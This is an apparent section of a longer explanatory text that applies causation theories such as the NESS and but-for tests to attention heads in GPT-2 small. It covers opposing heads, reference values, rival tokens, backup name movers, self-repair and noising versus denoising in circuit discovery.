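Under the "at least" description, a researcher only has to check that the head's vote is positive and that the votes meet a positive quota. The whole-head test can take much more work, because the researcher has to search for a set of other heads whose votes add up to a total in the window.

This is a form of the subset-sum problem, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target. If all the votes and the quota are whole numbers and the tested head has a vote of 1, the only whole number in its window is $q - 1$. Testing the head then means checking whether some of the other votes add up to exactly $q - 1$.

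Subset-sum is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every case as the list grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *Computing voting power in easy weighted voting games* (2008) reports that identifying a voter with no voting power, meaning one who is never critical, is also NP-hard. Once you have found a suitable set, you can easily confirm that a head passes, but showing that it fails means ruling out every set, and even GPT-2 small has far too many sets of heads to check one by one.

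This is rarely a serious obstacle in practice. With 20 other heads there are only about a million sets, which a computer can check quickly. With more heads, a researcher can round each vote to the nearest thousandth of a logit and count in thousandths, so that every vote is a whole number. Work on weighted voting, including *A Survey of Algorithms for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games*, often assumes whole-number votes.

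The computer then keeps a list of the totals that some set of heads can reach. The list starts with 0. For each of the other heads in turn, the computer adds that head's vote to every total on the list and records the results. Sets with the same total share one entry. With a quota of 8, there are 8,000 possible totals below the quota, so checking one head against 143 others takes at most about 1.1 million additions. This is a simple form of dynamic programming, which researchers use to calculate voting power. Yamazaki (2025) applies dynamic programming to bankruptcy games, which model how to divide an estate among competing claims.

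The researcher can also skip most of the heads, because if one head passes, every head with a larger vote passes too. The larger head's window contains the smaller head's, so the set that let the smaller head pass also works for the larger one, unless it already includes the larger head. In that case, the smaller head can take the larger one's place in the set. The researcher can therefore sort the heads by vote size, test one near the middle, and continue among the smaller heads if it passes or the larger heads if it fails. With 144 heads, this finds the smallest one that passes in at most eight tests.

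Rounding to the nearest thousandth can change the total of 143 votes by at most 0.07. Errors in measuring the votes may well be larger, so the researcher should also check whether a verdict stays the same when the votes and the quota change slightly.

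## Opposing heads and rival tokens: what makes a set sufficient

The calculations for unequal votes assumed that no head votes for "Lyon". In real models, some components push against the correct answer. Chughtai and colleagues found several in Pythia-2.8b that lowered the correct answer's logit relative to the average.

An opposing head can make a set of heads insufficient for a prediction when the set would otherwise be sufficient. Whether a set is sufficient therefore depends on what we assume the heads outside it are doing, which the NESS test doesn't specify.

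### What NESS leaves undefined

Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, complains that the NESS test looks precise but leaves "sufficient" undefined. In his version of Wright's tea example, a woman drinks poisoned tea, but someone shoots her dead before the poison can work. The poisoning should not count as a cause of her death. Yet the poisoning and her drinking the tea seem to be sufficient for her death, and drinking the tea would not be sufficient without the poison.

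Wright answers that the set must also include her being alive when the poison took effect, which she was not. Halpern replies that the other two conditions guarantee her death without this one, because either she was still alive at that point and the poison killed her, or she was already dead. And if the set does need more conditions, it is hard to know where to stop. Perhaps it should also include the facts that she was not immune to the poison and that nobody gave her an antidote.

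Halpern's own definition uses his equation-based models, in which a "context" settles everything the model takes as given. A set of events is sufficient if making them happen produces the outcome in every context. It is *strongly* sufficient if it remains sufficient whichever other actual facts you add. The poisoning is sufficient for the woman's death but not strongly sufficient, because once you add the fact that she did not die at the time the poison would have killed her, the poisoning no longer guarantees her death in contexts where nobody shoots her.

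Requiring a sufficient set to guarantee the outcome in every context is too strict. Halpern shows this with an election that a candidate won in fine weather but that bad weather would have cancelled. No set of votes guarantees a win in every context, so under that requirement no vote counts as a cause. He therefore also allows a version that considers only a chosen set of contexts. Attention heads need the same restriction, because on another text the MLPs might favour "Lyon" so strongly that no set of heads would be enough. A natural choice is to fix the text and everything in $B$, and vary only the heads.

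### Where to put the heads outside the set

Let $v_h$ be the actual vote of head $h$, and let $\ell_h$ be the vote that we suppose it casts if it is outside the set $S$. With a quota of $q$ and ties still going to "Paris", $S$ is sufficient if

$$\sum_{h \in S} v_h + \sum_{h \notin S} \ell_h \ge q$$

There are three obvious choices for $\ell_h$:

- If outside heads are at their reference values, $\ell_h$ is 0, because votes are measured against those values.
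- If they are at their actual values, $\ell_h$ is $v_h$.
- If they could be at any value they are capable of taking, "Paris" has to win even in the worst case, so $\ell_h$ is the lowest vote the head could cast.

Using actual values for every head outside the set makes the test useless. The left side is then the total of all the actual votes whichever set you choose, so every set is sufficient, including the empty one, and no head is critical. If you use the reference value for only the head being tested, the test becomes the but-for test. Actual values are helpful only for the heads that oppose "Paris".

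Suppose three heads have votes of +4, +1 and −1, and the quota is 4. The total is exactly 4, so "Paris" wins. Without the +1 head the total would be 3 and "Paris" would lose, so that head is a but-for cause.

| Supporting heads in the set | Total if the opposing head is at its reference value | Total if the opposing head stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| +4 | 4, sufficient | 3, not sufficient |
| +1 | 1, not sufficient | 0, not sufficient |
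| +4 and +1 | 5, sufficient | 4, sufficient |

If the opposing head is set to its reference value, the +4 head is sufficient alone. No minimal sufficient set then contains the +1 head, so it fails the strong version of NESS, even though "Paris" would lose without it in the actual run. If the opposing head keeps its actual value, "Paris" needs both supporting heads, and both pass the strong version. The +1 head passes the weak version in either case, as Ben did.

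Wright's "at least" description would let the +1 head count as a cause here, since the large head voted at least 3. But it fails when "Paris" would win with no heads. Suppose everything else in the model puts "Paris" ahead by 0.5 and two heads vote +1 and −1. "Paris" wins by 0.5 and would lose by 0.5 without the +1 head. If you leave out the opposing head, the empty set is sufficient, so no set of supporting heads has a critical member, however finely you divide their votes.

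Keeping only the opposing heads in place follows from a rule that treats all heads alike. Each head outside the set can take either its actual value or its reference value, and the set is sufficient only if "Paris" wins in every combination. In the worst combination, the outside heads that support "Paris" are at their reference values and those that oppose it are at their actual values, so $\ell_h = \min(v_h, 0)$. This rule is similar to Halpern's strong sufficiency, because the set has to remain sufficient when you add back any of the other heads' actual votes.

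Under this rule, adding a head to a sufficient set never makes the set insufficient, so the weak and strong versions of NESS give the same results. Every but-for cause passes the NESS test. An opposing head never passes, because its vote of −1 counts against "Paris" whether the head is inside the set or outside it.

### Does a "no" count as an act?

Felsenthal and Machover (2008), in *A Note on Measuring Voters’ Responsibility*, discuss a similar choice for voters who pass a bill, comparing two versions of NESS. Both require that the voter voted yes and was critical in some winning coalition, meaning a group whose support is enough to pass the bill. One version allows the coalition to include people who voted no, while the other allows only people who voted yes.

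In their example, six voters, *a* to *f*, vote on a bill. The bill passes if its supporters include *a*, *b* and *c*, or *a*, *b* and *d*, or *a*, *e* and *f*. Everyone except *f* votes yes. Voters *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* satisfy both versions. Voter *e* can be critical only in a coalition that includes *f*, who voted no, so *e* satisfies only the version that allows *f* into the coalition.

Felsenthal and Machover tentatively suggest that the right version depends on what a "no" is. To make *c* critical, you have to imagine that *d* voted no. If voting no is the same kind of act as voting yes, it is just as reasonable to imagine that *f* voted yes, and *e* should pass. If a "no" is the default, a mere failure to act, then *e* should fail. They think this arguably holds under the qualified-majority rule of the EU's Council of Ministers, where abstaining has the same effect as voting no. Counting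 *e* would then be like blaming a man's death partly on the unpoisoned wine he drank with his poisoned mushrooms, on the grounds that the wine would have killed him if it had been poisoned too.

They prefer the version that allows only actual supporters. Suppose *a*, *b*, *e* and *f* vote yes. The bill needs *a*, *e* and *f* to pass, while *b* is not critical in any coalition of actual supporters. Yet the responsibility measure they derive from the looser version gives *b* more responsibility than *e* or *f*. Wright's requirement that every condition in the set existed also supports the stricter version.

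The analogy between heads and these voters fails because a head can subtract. In Felsenthal and Machover's voting games, the result depends only on who votes yes, and an extra "yes" never defeats a bill, so it makes no difference whether you treat a "no" voter as absent or as voting no. Removing an opposing head, by contrast, raises the margin. Felsenthal and Machover mention another possible argument for the stricter version, that people who voted against the result are irrelevant to it and should be left out. For heads, leaving out the opponents is the mistake that made the +1 head fail. A closer comparison would be a committee whose members can abstain and where the "yes" votes have to outnumber the "no" votes.

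### A head that could have opposed more strongly

Braham and van Hees call a group of people sufficient for an outcome only if the outcome follows whatever everyone else does. Likewise, a set of heads would be sufficient for a prediction only if the prediction follows whatever values the other heads can take. Under this test, a head that votes against the prediction can count as one of its causes.

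Suppose the quota is 2, one head votes +4 and could not have voted below 0, and another votes −1 but could have voted as low as −3. "Paris" wins with a total of 3. The +4 vote is not sufficient alone, because the other head could have reduced the total to 1. The two actual votes are sufficient together, so each is critical, and the head that voted against "Paris" counts as a cause of the "Paris" prediction.

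You can see why by subtracting the lowest possible votes of all the heads from both sides of the condition for sufficiency:

$$\sum_{h \in S} (v_h - \ell_h) \ge q - \sum_{\text{all } h} \ell_h$$

This is the ordinary test with each head's lowest possible value as its reference. The two heads now have votes of +4 and +2, and the quota is 5. The opponent's vote is +2 because its original vote of −1 is 2 above its lowest possible value of −3.

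This verdict is partly right, since "Paris" was guaranteed to win only because the opposing head was not stronger. But it is strange to call something a cause because it could have opposed the outcome more strongly. Halpern raises a similar worry about negative facts in NESS sets. If a hospital has 100 doctors and the one assigned to a patient forgets to treat him, it is unclear whether the set may also include the fact that none of the other 99 treated him.

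Another of Halpern's examples has the same structure as the two heads. An assassin decides at the last minute not to poison someone's coffee, and a bodyguard has put an antidote in it. The antidote guarantees survival whatever the assassin does, so the any-value test counts it as a cause of survival. Halpern thinks most people would disagree, because there was no poison.

The results become worse if you also allow "at least" descriptions. Any vote above a head's lowest possible value then counts as a positive vote. If "Paris" would lose in the worst case, every head with such a vote passes the test, including one that votes −2.9 and could have voted −3. Almost every head in a model would then be a cause of almost every prediction.

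It is also unclear how to decide what a head's lowest possible vote is. In Halpern's version of the two-polluter case, the smaller discharge counts as a cause only if the larger polluter could have discharged less without stopping altogether. Halpern thinks the possible values should depend on the options the polluter had, for example whether its only control was an on-off switch.

An attention head has no options in this sense, but its vote on a given text does have a lower limit. Its attention weights are never negative and add up to 1, so if the contents of each position stay fixed, its vote measured against zero can't be lower than if it gave all its weight to the position that would give the lowest vote. A researcher could instead use the lowest vote in a large sample of texts, which would probably be a different number. For the assassin, Halpern proposes ignoring possibilities that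 are less normal than what actually happened. A researcher could similarly exclude votes that a head almost never casts, but would then have to decide how rare a vote must be to exclude it.

The any-value test considers the worst case, so it is better suited to finding which heads' outputs you would have to protect to keep anyone from changing the answer by tampering with the others.

### Sufficient reasons

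Classifiers are programs that sort inputs into categories, and researchers who explain their decisions apply the any-value idea to parts of the input. A "sufficient reason" is a set of facts about the input that guarantees the decision whatever the rest of the input is. They call a minimal one a prime implicant, a term from logic. Suppose a classifier answers yes whenever *A* or *B* is true, and only *A* is true in this input. The truth of *A* is a sufficient reason for the answer, because changing *B* can't change the answer.

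Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) worked out when sufficient explanations exist in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*. If all inputs have the same fixed size, every input has one, because the complete input can serve as its own explanation. Texts and molecules may not have one, because one complete input can be part of another. For example, "great" is positive but "not great" is negative, so even the complete text "great" does not guarantee a positive label. The researchers found such conflicts in nine of ten datasets. In SST-2, a collection of phrases from film reviews, 21% of the phrases also appear inside a phrase with the opposite label.

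A model has a fixed list of heads, so a sufficient set always exists. Given the text and the rest of the model, the actual votes of all the heads together guarantee the winning token. But the "not great" example still has a counterpart among heads. If the votes are +4, +1 and −1 and the quota is 4, the +4 head is sufficient by itself, but adding the −1 head lowers the total to 3, so those two heads together are not sufficient.

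Weinbauer and colleagues also discuss a weaker standard, deletion sufficiency, which only considers removing parts of the original input. In its full form, the decision must stay the same no matter which parts outside the explanation you delete. A common shortcut is to delete everything outside the explanation at once and check whether the decision changes.

The shortcut corresponds to setting every outside head to its reference value, and the +4 head would count as sufficient under it. The full form corresponds to keeping opposing heads in place. The +4 head is not sufficient under this form because deleting only the +1 head leaves a total of 3. An experimenter who ablates everything outside a set and sees "Paris" win should therefore also test the set with the opposing heads restored.

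Deletion sufficiency has its own weakness in that it can be trivial. Weinbauer and colleagues point out that a single node is a deletion-sufficient explanation of why a network contains no loops, because deleting nodes or links never creates a loop. The same happens with heads if "Paris" would win no matter which of them you ablated.

### When the reference value reverses a vote

The choice of reference value can even determine whether a head supports or opposes "Paris". Suppose a head adds 0.3 to the margin on this text but 0.5 on average. Its vote is +0.3 when measured against zero and −0.2 when measured against its average.

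The choice of what replaces a head's output can change whether the head is a cause. Suppose everything else puts "Lyon" ahead by 0.2 and the head shifts the margin by 0.3 toward "Paris", so "Paris" wins by 0.1. Replacing the head's output with zero makes "Lyon" win, so the head is a but-for cause of "Paris". Replacing it with the head's average output makes "Paris" win by 0.3, so the head is not a cause and counts as an opponent.

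Both descriptions are correct, because the head favoured "Paris" but less than it usually does. A claim that a head "opposed" a token is incomplete without the reference value.

### Several rivals

So far "Lyon" has been the only rival, but GPT-2 chooses from about 50,000 tokens, and the winner has to beat all the others. A head has a separate vote $v_{h,r}$ for the winner against each rival $r$, and each rival sets its own quota $q_r$. If we keep opposing heads in place, a set $S$ is sufficient when

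$$\sum_{h \in S} v_{h,r} + \sum_{h \notin S} \min(v_{h,r}, 0) \ge q_r \quad \text{for every rival } r$$

Suppose there are three tokens. Without heads A and B, the logits are 0 for X, 2 for Y and 2 for Z. Head A adds 3 to X and 2 to Z, while head B subtracts 2 from Z.

| Heads present | Logit of X | Logit of Y | Logit of Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 2 | 2 | Y and Z tie |
| A only | 3 | 2 | 4 | Z |
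| B only | 0 | 2 | 0 | Y |
| A and B | 3 | 2 | 2 | X |

Against Y, head A has a vote of 3 and head B has a vote of 0. Against Z, A has a vote of 1 and B has a vote of 2. The quota is 2 in each case, so A meets it alone against Y but only with B against Z. X therefore wins only if both heads are present, which makes both of them causes, even though B adds nothing to X's logit. Without B, A would help Z to win, because A raises Z's logit as well as X's.

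A researcher who ranked heads by how much they add to the winner's logit would give B a score of zero. Comparing X only with the runner-up can also miss B. If B subtracted 3 from Z instead of 2, Z would finish last with a logit of 1 and Y would be the runner-up, but Z would win if B were removed. The heads that suppress impossible digits in the grid-filling transformer can help a digit win in the same way.

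A head that adds 1 to X and 3 to Z helps X against Y but harms it against Z, so the formula computes the worst case separately for each rival. Most of the 50,000 tokens will not matter, because they are too far behind for any combination of ablations to make them win.

### Livengood's third candidate

In *Actual causation and simple voting scenarios* (2013), the philosopher Jonathan Livengood found that a third option also causes trouble for theories of causation. In a message published by The American Prospect, he said his paper criticises current theories for "saying weird things about three-candidate elections". *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) discusses one of Livengood's examples in detail.

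Suppose Adams beats Baker by 17 votes to 2. On the earlier versions of Halpern and Pearl's definition of causation, which let you imagine changes to other people's votes, each vote for Adams is a cause of her victory and neither vote for Baker is. But if there is also a third candidate, Cole, who receives no votes, the two votes for Baker are causes of Adams's victory as well.

To see why, imagine that eight of Adams's supporters had voted for Cole, making the result 9–2–8. Adams still wins. But if one of Baker's supporters had also voted for Cole, Adams and Cole would have tied with nine votes each. In this scenario, Adams's victory depends on that person voting for Baker rather than Cole.

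Livengood also observes that people say Ralph Nader caused Al Gore to lose the 2000 American presidential election, but not that Gore caused Nader to lose. A simple model treats the two claims alike. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* suggests taking the votes of firm supporters as given, or preferring more normal contingencies. Lang (2026), in *Causality, Harm, and Elections*, applies the second idea to the French election of 2002, in which the socialist Lionel Jospin narrowly missed the final round. Several smaller candidates had each taken enough votes to keep him out, but most people blamed Christiane Taubira, whose decision to run was the most unusual. Using a head's average as its reference value has a similar effect, because the head then gets credit only for departing from its usual behaviour.

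Halpern's modified definition counts a voter only as a member of a group whose changed votes would have prevented the victory, and every member of the group must be needed. According to *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), this definition gives a different verdict from the previous version on Livengood's example, which appears in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). But *What caused what* (2017) reports that Halpern revised his verdict in 2016 and called the votes for Baker parts of causes. Under the definition as stated here, those votes should not count as parts of causes. If eight of Adams's supporters had switched to Baker, Baker would have won 10–9, so a group with eight of them does not need any of Baker's voters. Seven of Adams's supporters would not be enough, even with both of Baker's.

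The any-value version of NESS also excludes the votes for Baker in the 17–2–0 election. Any ten votes for Adams are a majority, so they guarantee her victory. Nine votes for her would not be enough, even with Baker's two votes added to the set, because the other eight voters could all have voted for Baker.

In closer elections, however, votes for losing candidates can count as causes. *What caused what* describes an election in which 15 voters split 7–4–4. Under the paper's own theory, the cause is the winner's seven votes together with two votes for each loser. The seven votes alone don't guarantee victory, since the other eight people could all have chosen the same rival. Once two votes for each rival are fixed, only four votes remain, so neither rival can get more than six. Each of the four fixed votes for the losers is critical because, if it could change, the other rival could reach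 seven and tie with the winner.

This problem usually doesn't arise for attention heads if the reference value is zero. A head that adds 2 to Y has a vote of −2 for X against Y and 0 for X against Z, so it can't be a cause of X. A person who votes for Baker could have voted for Cole instead, but a head with an output of zero adds nothing to either rival.

The problem can return if the reference value is the head's output on another prompt. Suppose everything else gives X a logit of 3, Y a logit of 0 and Z a logit of 2. The head adds 2 to Y on this prompt and 2 to Z on the other. X wins on this prompt because Y and Z both have 2. If a researcher replaces the head's output with its output on the other prompt, Z has 4 and wins. The head is therefore a but-for cause of X, although it supported only Y. Using the head's average output as the reference value can have the same effect if the head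 usually supports Z. The verdict is less strange if the researcher says that X won because the head supported Y rather than Z.

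## Backup heads and what ablation tests detect

The examples so far assume that removing one head leaves every other head's vote unchanged. In a real model, only heads in the same layer or an earlier one are guaranteed to keep their votes. A later head reads the residual stream, which contains the outputs of all the earlier heads, and both its attention weights and what it copies depend on what it reads. Ablating a head can therefore change the votes of heads in later layers on the same text.

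If the later heads relied on the ablated head, their votes shrink too, and the margin falls by more than the one lost vote. If their votes for the winning token grow, they make up for some of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. An opposing head can also contribute by opposing less. When its vote moves from −2 to −1, the margin gains as much as it would from a new vote of 1.

### The heads that replaced the name movers

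The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary" and the rival is "John". Over 100,000 such prompts, the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average margin of 3.56.

They first looked for heads that act directly on the logits. They replaced each head's output with its output on a version of the sentence with three unrelated names, and let the replacement reach the logits without passing through any other head. Replacing the output of any one of three heads greatly reduced the margin. These heads attend to "Mary" and copy it, so they called them name movers.

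They then ablated all three name movers at once and let activations in the rest of the model change as a result. The margin fell by only 5%. When they repeated their search in the ablated model, they found other heads acting directly on the logits, and they called the eight strongest "backup name movers".

Wang and colleagues say in their summary that backup heads take on this role only when the name movers are ablated, but their closer examination found that four of the eight already behaved much like name movers before the ablation. Those four were therefore probably already voting for "Mary". Of the other four, two attended to both names equally and copied both, so their votes were probably close to zero. One mostly copied "John" from its first appearance, and one seemed to copy the subject of the clause, which was also "John", so these two probably voted for "John".

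Mueller classifies backup heads as a case of preemption, along with the "Hydra effect", another form of self-repair that McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023. That classification is only partly right if a backup head was already voting before the ablation. A head whose vote rises from 0.4 to 1.4 after an ablation contributed 0.4 to the original answer, and only the extra vote of 1 was preempted.

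### Was an idle backup head a cause?

The clearest case is a backup head that adds nothing in the original run. Suppose the rest of the model favours "Lyon" by 0.5 and head A has a vote of 1 for "Paris". Head B, in a later layer, has a vote of 0, which rises to 1 if A is ablated. Ablating either head alone leaves "Paris" ahead by 0.5, so neither head passes the but-for test.

NESS counts head A as a cause, but not head B. Head B is like the poison in Wright's example, which was in tea that Mary never drank. A set of conditions sufficient for death by poisoning has to include her drinking the tea. A set sufficient for "Paris" through head B has to include a vote of 1 from B, and B's vote was not 1.

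Stapleton's "targeted but-for test" does count B as a cause. When you remove A, "Paris" still wins, but when you then remove B as well, "Lyon" wins. If votes never changed and no head opposed "Paris", her test would give the same result as the whole-head version of NESS, because the other heads left in place would form the sufficient set. Self-repair changes the votes, so the two tests give different results.

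Wright reports that, for such cases, Stapleton forbids removing a factor that completely preempted the effect of the one you are testing. You could then not remove A, so B would no longer count as a cause. Wright calls this restriction circular because you have to know that B was preempted before you can apply the test. In a language model, you can find this out without the test by reading B's vote in the original run, but then you already know whether B was a cause and no longer need the test.

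Ablations can hide the difference between a backup and a second voter. The table gives the margin of "Paris" over "Lyon" for the idle backup and for a case in which both heads always have a vote of 1.

| Heads ablated | Both heads always vote 1 | B votes 1 only if A is ablated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and B | −0.5 | −0.5 |

In every row, the same token wins in both columns, so a researcher who records only the winner can't tell the two cases apart, even after trying every possible ablation. Stapleton claimed that an exhaustive set of such experiments would reveal any overdetermination. The table supports Wright's objection that they can't show which of several competing causal stories is true.

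The margins differ in the first row, but a researcher can test the difference more directly by ablating both heads and then inserting the output that B had in the original run. If B was a second voter, "Paris" wins by 0.5. If B was an idle backup, its recorded output adds nothing and "Lyon" still wins.

Someone who counts B as a cause could reply that B's readiness was a real condition in the original run, since it was already true that B would vote for "Paris" if A did not. Given the rest of the model, this fact guarantees "Paris" by itself, because either A votes or B does. Readiness therefore seems to pass the NESS test, much as the poisoning seemed to pass in Halpern's version of the tea example.

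The best response is to keep the rule that a set can contain only votes actually cast. The margin formula adds up votes, and B's availability as a backup added nothing to the total. It did make the prediction harder to disrupt, which matters for questions about robustness. If a researcher ablates A, B does vote, and its vote is a but-for cause of "Paris" in the ablated run, but B was still not a cause in the original run.

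### The minimality criterion

Wang and colleagues used a test close to Stapleton's to check their account of the whole task. They proposed a circuit, a part of the model that they claimed does the task, and ran it alone by ablating the rest of the model. The circuit has 26 heads, including the name movers, the backups and two heads that vote against the right name. Each member of the circuit is a head at a particular position in the text.

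Their minimality criterion is meant to exclude irrelevant members. Let $C$ be the circuit and let $F$ be the average margin after the specified ablations. For every member $v$, there has to be some set $K$ of other members for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. In other words, you have to be able to remove some of the other members in such a way that removing $v$ then makes a considerable difference.

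This is Stapleton's test without her restriction on preempting factors and with three other changes. It measures the margin instead of which token wins, it doesn't require the right name to still be winning just before you remove $v$, and it counts changes in either direction, so a head that opposes the right name can also pass. The criterion needs $K$ because the effect of removing one head can depend on which others are present. If votes were fixed, removing $v$ would change the margin by $v$'s vote for any choice of $K$.

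An idle backup can therefore satisfy the criterion. A test of what caused "Mary" on one sentence should not count such a backup, but a circuit meant to predict how the model behaves when parts of it are missing can reasonably include one. The researchers also wanted their circuit to be complete, meaning that removing any set of its members from both the circuit and the full model should leave the two with similar margins.

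The researchers compared their circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup heads and the opposing heads. With nothing removed, the simpler circuit matched the full model's margin about as well as theirs did. But when they removed random sets of circuit members, or whole classes of heads, the full model did much better than the simpler circuit. Including the backup heads therefore did little to help reproduce the original behaviour, but it mattered for predicting the effects of ablations.

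Every member of the larger circuit met the minimality criterion, though the threshold was low, since effects as small as about 1% of the original margin, or 0.04 logits, were enough. The circuit did less well on completeness, which the researchers tested by searching step by step for the most damaging sets of heads to remove. Removing some of these sets made the circuit and the full model differ by up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original margin. The 26 heads therefore still don't account for everything the model can do after an ablation.

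### Should the other heads be free to respond?

A researcher who ablates a head can let later heads recompute their outputs or freeze them at their outputs from the original run. To compare the two methods, suppose we add an eighth head, in a later layer, to the seven heads with votes of 1. The eighth head's vote is 0 in the original run and rises by 1 for each of the seven that is missing, up to 2. As before, "Lyon" is 4.5 ahead without any votes.

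| Heads ablated, out of the first seven | Margin with the eighth head frozen | Margin with the eighth head free to respond |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | −2.5 | −0.5 |

When votes were fixed, measuring the margin was enough to detect every head. If the eighth head is free to respond, however, ablating any one of the other seven leaves the margin at 2.5, so measuring the margin no longer detects them. Freezing the eighth head makes all seven votes detectable again. The name movers showed the same pattern. Replacing their direct contributions lowered the margin considerably, but ablating them with the rest of the model free to respond hardly lowered it.

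The free version is the right one for predicting what the model would do without certain heads. Someone who wants to delete heads to make a model smaller, or to stop it from giving a particular answer, needs to know that removing three heads won't change the answer here but removing five will. The frozen version measures what the heads contributed directly to the answer the model actually gave.

Freezing creates a state the model would never reach by itself, with the eighth head idle even though other heads are missing. This is a good reason not to use frozen runs to predict behaviour, but it is a weak objection to NESS, which depends only on whether the recorded votes were enough. You can check that by adding them up, without supposing that the model could run in that state.

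Ablation can also make a set of heads appear sufficient when its recorded votes were not enough. Suppose a researcher ablates heads 4 to 7 to test whether heads 1 to 3 and the eighth head are sufficient for "Paris". If the eighth head can respond to the ablation, its vote rises to two, the total reaches five and "Paris" wins, although the set's recorded votes total only three. To test whether the recorded votes were enough, the researcher has to hold every head in the set at its recorded output.

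### Early heads that act through later ones

Freezing later heads hides any influence that earlier heads have through them. In the circuit for "Mary", four heads in earlier layers carry the information that "John" has already appeared twice, which makes the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than the first "John". When Wang and colleagues blocked this influence, the name movers paid more attention to "John" and the margin fell significantly. But only a few heads in the final layers have large direct effects on the logits, so a test that froze the name movers would mostly miss these four.

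Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, offers a useful way to describe them. On his reading of Wright, a condition $c$ is a direct NESS cause of $e$ if there is a set $W$ of other conditions that actually held, such that:

1. $c$ and $W$ together guarantee $e$, whatever values the remaining variables take.
2. $W$ alone does not guarantee $e$.

A condition is a NESS cause, though not necessarily a direct one, if a chain of direct causes leads from it to the effect. The name movers' votes can be direct causes of the answer "Mary". The four earlier heads can be indirect causes, because their outputs help cause the name movers to vote for "Mary".

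Whether an earlier part of the model counts as a cause of "Mary" depends on how you describe the intermediate effect. If that effect is the exact size of a name mover's vote, almost any earlier part that changes the vote slightly is a cause of it, and so counts as a cause of "Mary" too. It seems better to ask what caused the name movers to vote for "Mary" strongly enough for it to win.

Chains can also produce strange results when there is a backup. In an example that Beckers discusses, a trainee assassin is supposed to shoot someone, and his supervisor will shoot if he doesn't. The trainee's shot would be a direct cause of the death, but his failure to shoot would also count as a cause, because it would cause the supervisor's shot, which would cause the death. Similarly, if ablating head A makes head B vote, A's absence counts as a cause of "Paris".

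Mueller discusses a similar case in which a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. Surviving depended on ducking, and ducking depended on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Mueller expects dependence to break down along chains like this often in neural networks, because many routes usually connect two parts that are several layers apart. An early head might push toward "Lyon" and so cause a later head to suppress "Lyon". It would be odd to call the early head's push a cause of "Paris" when "Paris" would also have won without it.

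Beckers avoids these results by comparing routes. A cause must lead to the effect along some route, and it must have an alternative that would not have led to the effect along the same route or a shortened version of it. The trainee's shot counts as a cause because it kills directly, whereas holding fire would have led to the death only through the supervisor. Holding fire does not count, because its route goes through the supervisor and a shot by the trainee would have killed by the shorter, direct route. The rule also excludes the boulder and the push toward "Lyon". The later definition in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* uses networks of intermediate steps instead of single routes.

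Despite these problems, a researcher who ignores chains can miss how an important part of the model gets its information. Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a small research model. An earlier study had found a feature (a pattern of activity within a layer) that promotes the next number in a numbered list. The study's diagram showed nothing feeding into this feature because its search measured effects only on the final output. Mueller measured effects on the feature itself and found a chain leading to it, from detectors of particular numbers to detectors of number sequences and then of increasing sequences. The drawback is that such searches return many more parts, here including one that responds to numbered citations.

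### What noising and denoising find

Mueller argues that intervening on one part at a time systematically misses redundant causes. In cases of preemption, he expects simple ablations to find the main cause but miss the backup. That expectation fails if the backup can fully replace the main cause, because ablating the main cause then changes nothing and the search finds neither. Wang and colleagues found the name movers in a test that kept the other heads from responding.

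He also answers the objection that neural networks produce graded effects, so even a redundant part should have a measurable effect. Researchers usually choose a cut-off and discard every part whose effect falls below it. If other parts make up for most of a part's contribution when it is ablated, its measured effect can fall below the cut-off even if its vote was large.

He recommends combining ablations with the opposite intervention, injecting high activity into an inactive part to see whether the behaviour appears. This would find an idle backup by showing what the head can do, but it wouldn't show what the head did. Inserting the head's recorded output, as in the experiment with heads A and B, avoids this problem.

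Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, studied a similar pair of interventions. Noising starts from a normal run and replaces the values of some parts with those from a run on a corrupted prompt, such as one with different names. Denoising starts from the corrupted run and restores some parts to their normal-run values. They describe a model's connections using three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER gate adds its inputs.

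Noising one input of an AND gate stops the gate from working, so noising finds all the inputs. Noising one input of an OR gate changes nothing, since another input is enough. Denoising gives the opposite results, because restoring one input is enough for an OR gate but not for an AND gate. Both interventions find all the inputs of an ADDER gate, since each input changes the sum.

Chen and colleagues therefore ran both interventions on GPT-2 small, using three existing methods for finding circuits and three tasks, including the one with "Mary" and "John". They classified a connection as part of an AND gate if they found it only by noising, an OR gate if they found it only by denoising, and an ADDER gate if they found it both ways. To check the labels, they removed one or two connections leading to the same part and measured how far the model's output probabilities changed. For OR gates, removing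 one connection had little effect. For AND gates, removing two had about the same effect as removing one, and for ADDER gates, removing two had a considerably larger effect.

Removing the circuits found with both interventions damaged the model's performance more than removing circuits of the same size found with noising alone, which suggests that noising had missed some of the redundant connections. The combined circuits were also more stable when the researchers repeated each search with 30 random seeds and counted how many connections differed between pairs of circuits. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the "Mary" task, pairs found with noising alone differed in more connections than pairs found with both interventions, by an average of 89.6 for one search method, 21.8 for another and 4.7 for the third.

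In the circuits for this task, OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. The three name movers fed into the final output through an ADDER gate, as you would expect if their votes add up.

In 2024, Mueller wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The OR gates are inconclusive evidence of it. Chen and colleagues say that the connections in an OR gate may be either backups or interchangeable. The table for heads A and B shows that the winning token can follow the same OR pattern whether both heads voted or only one did.

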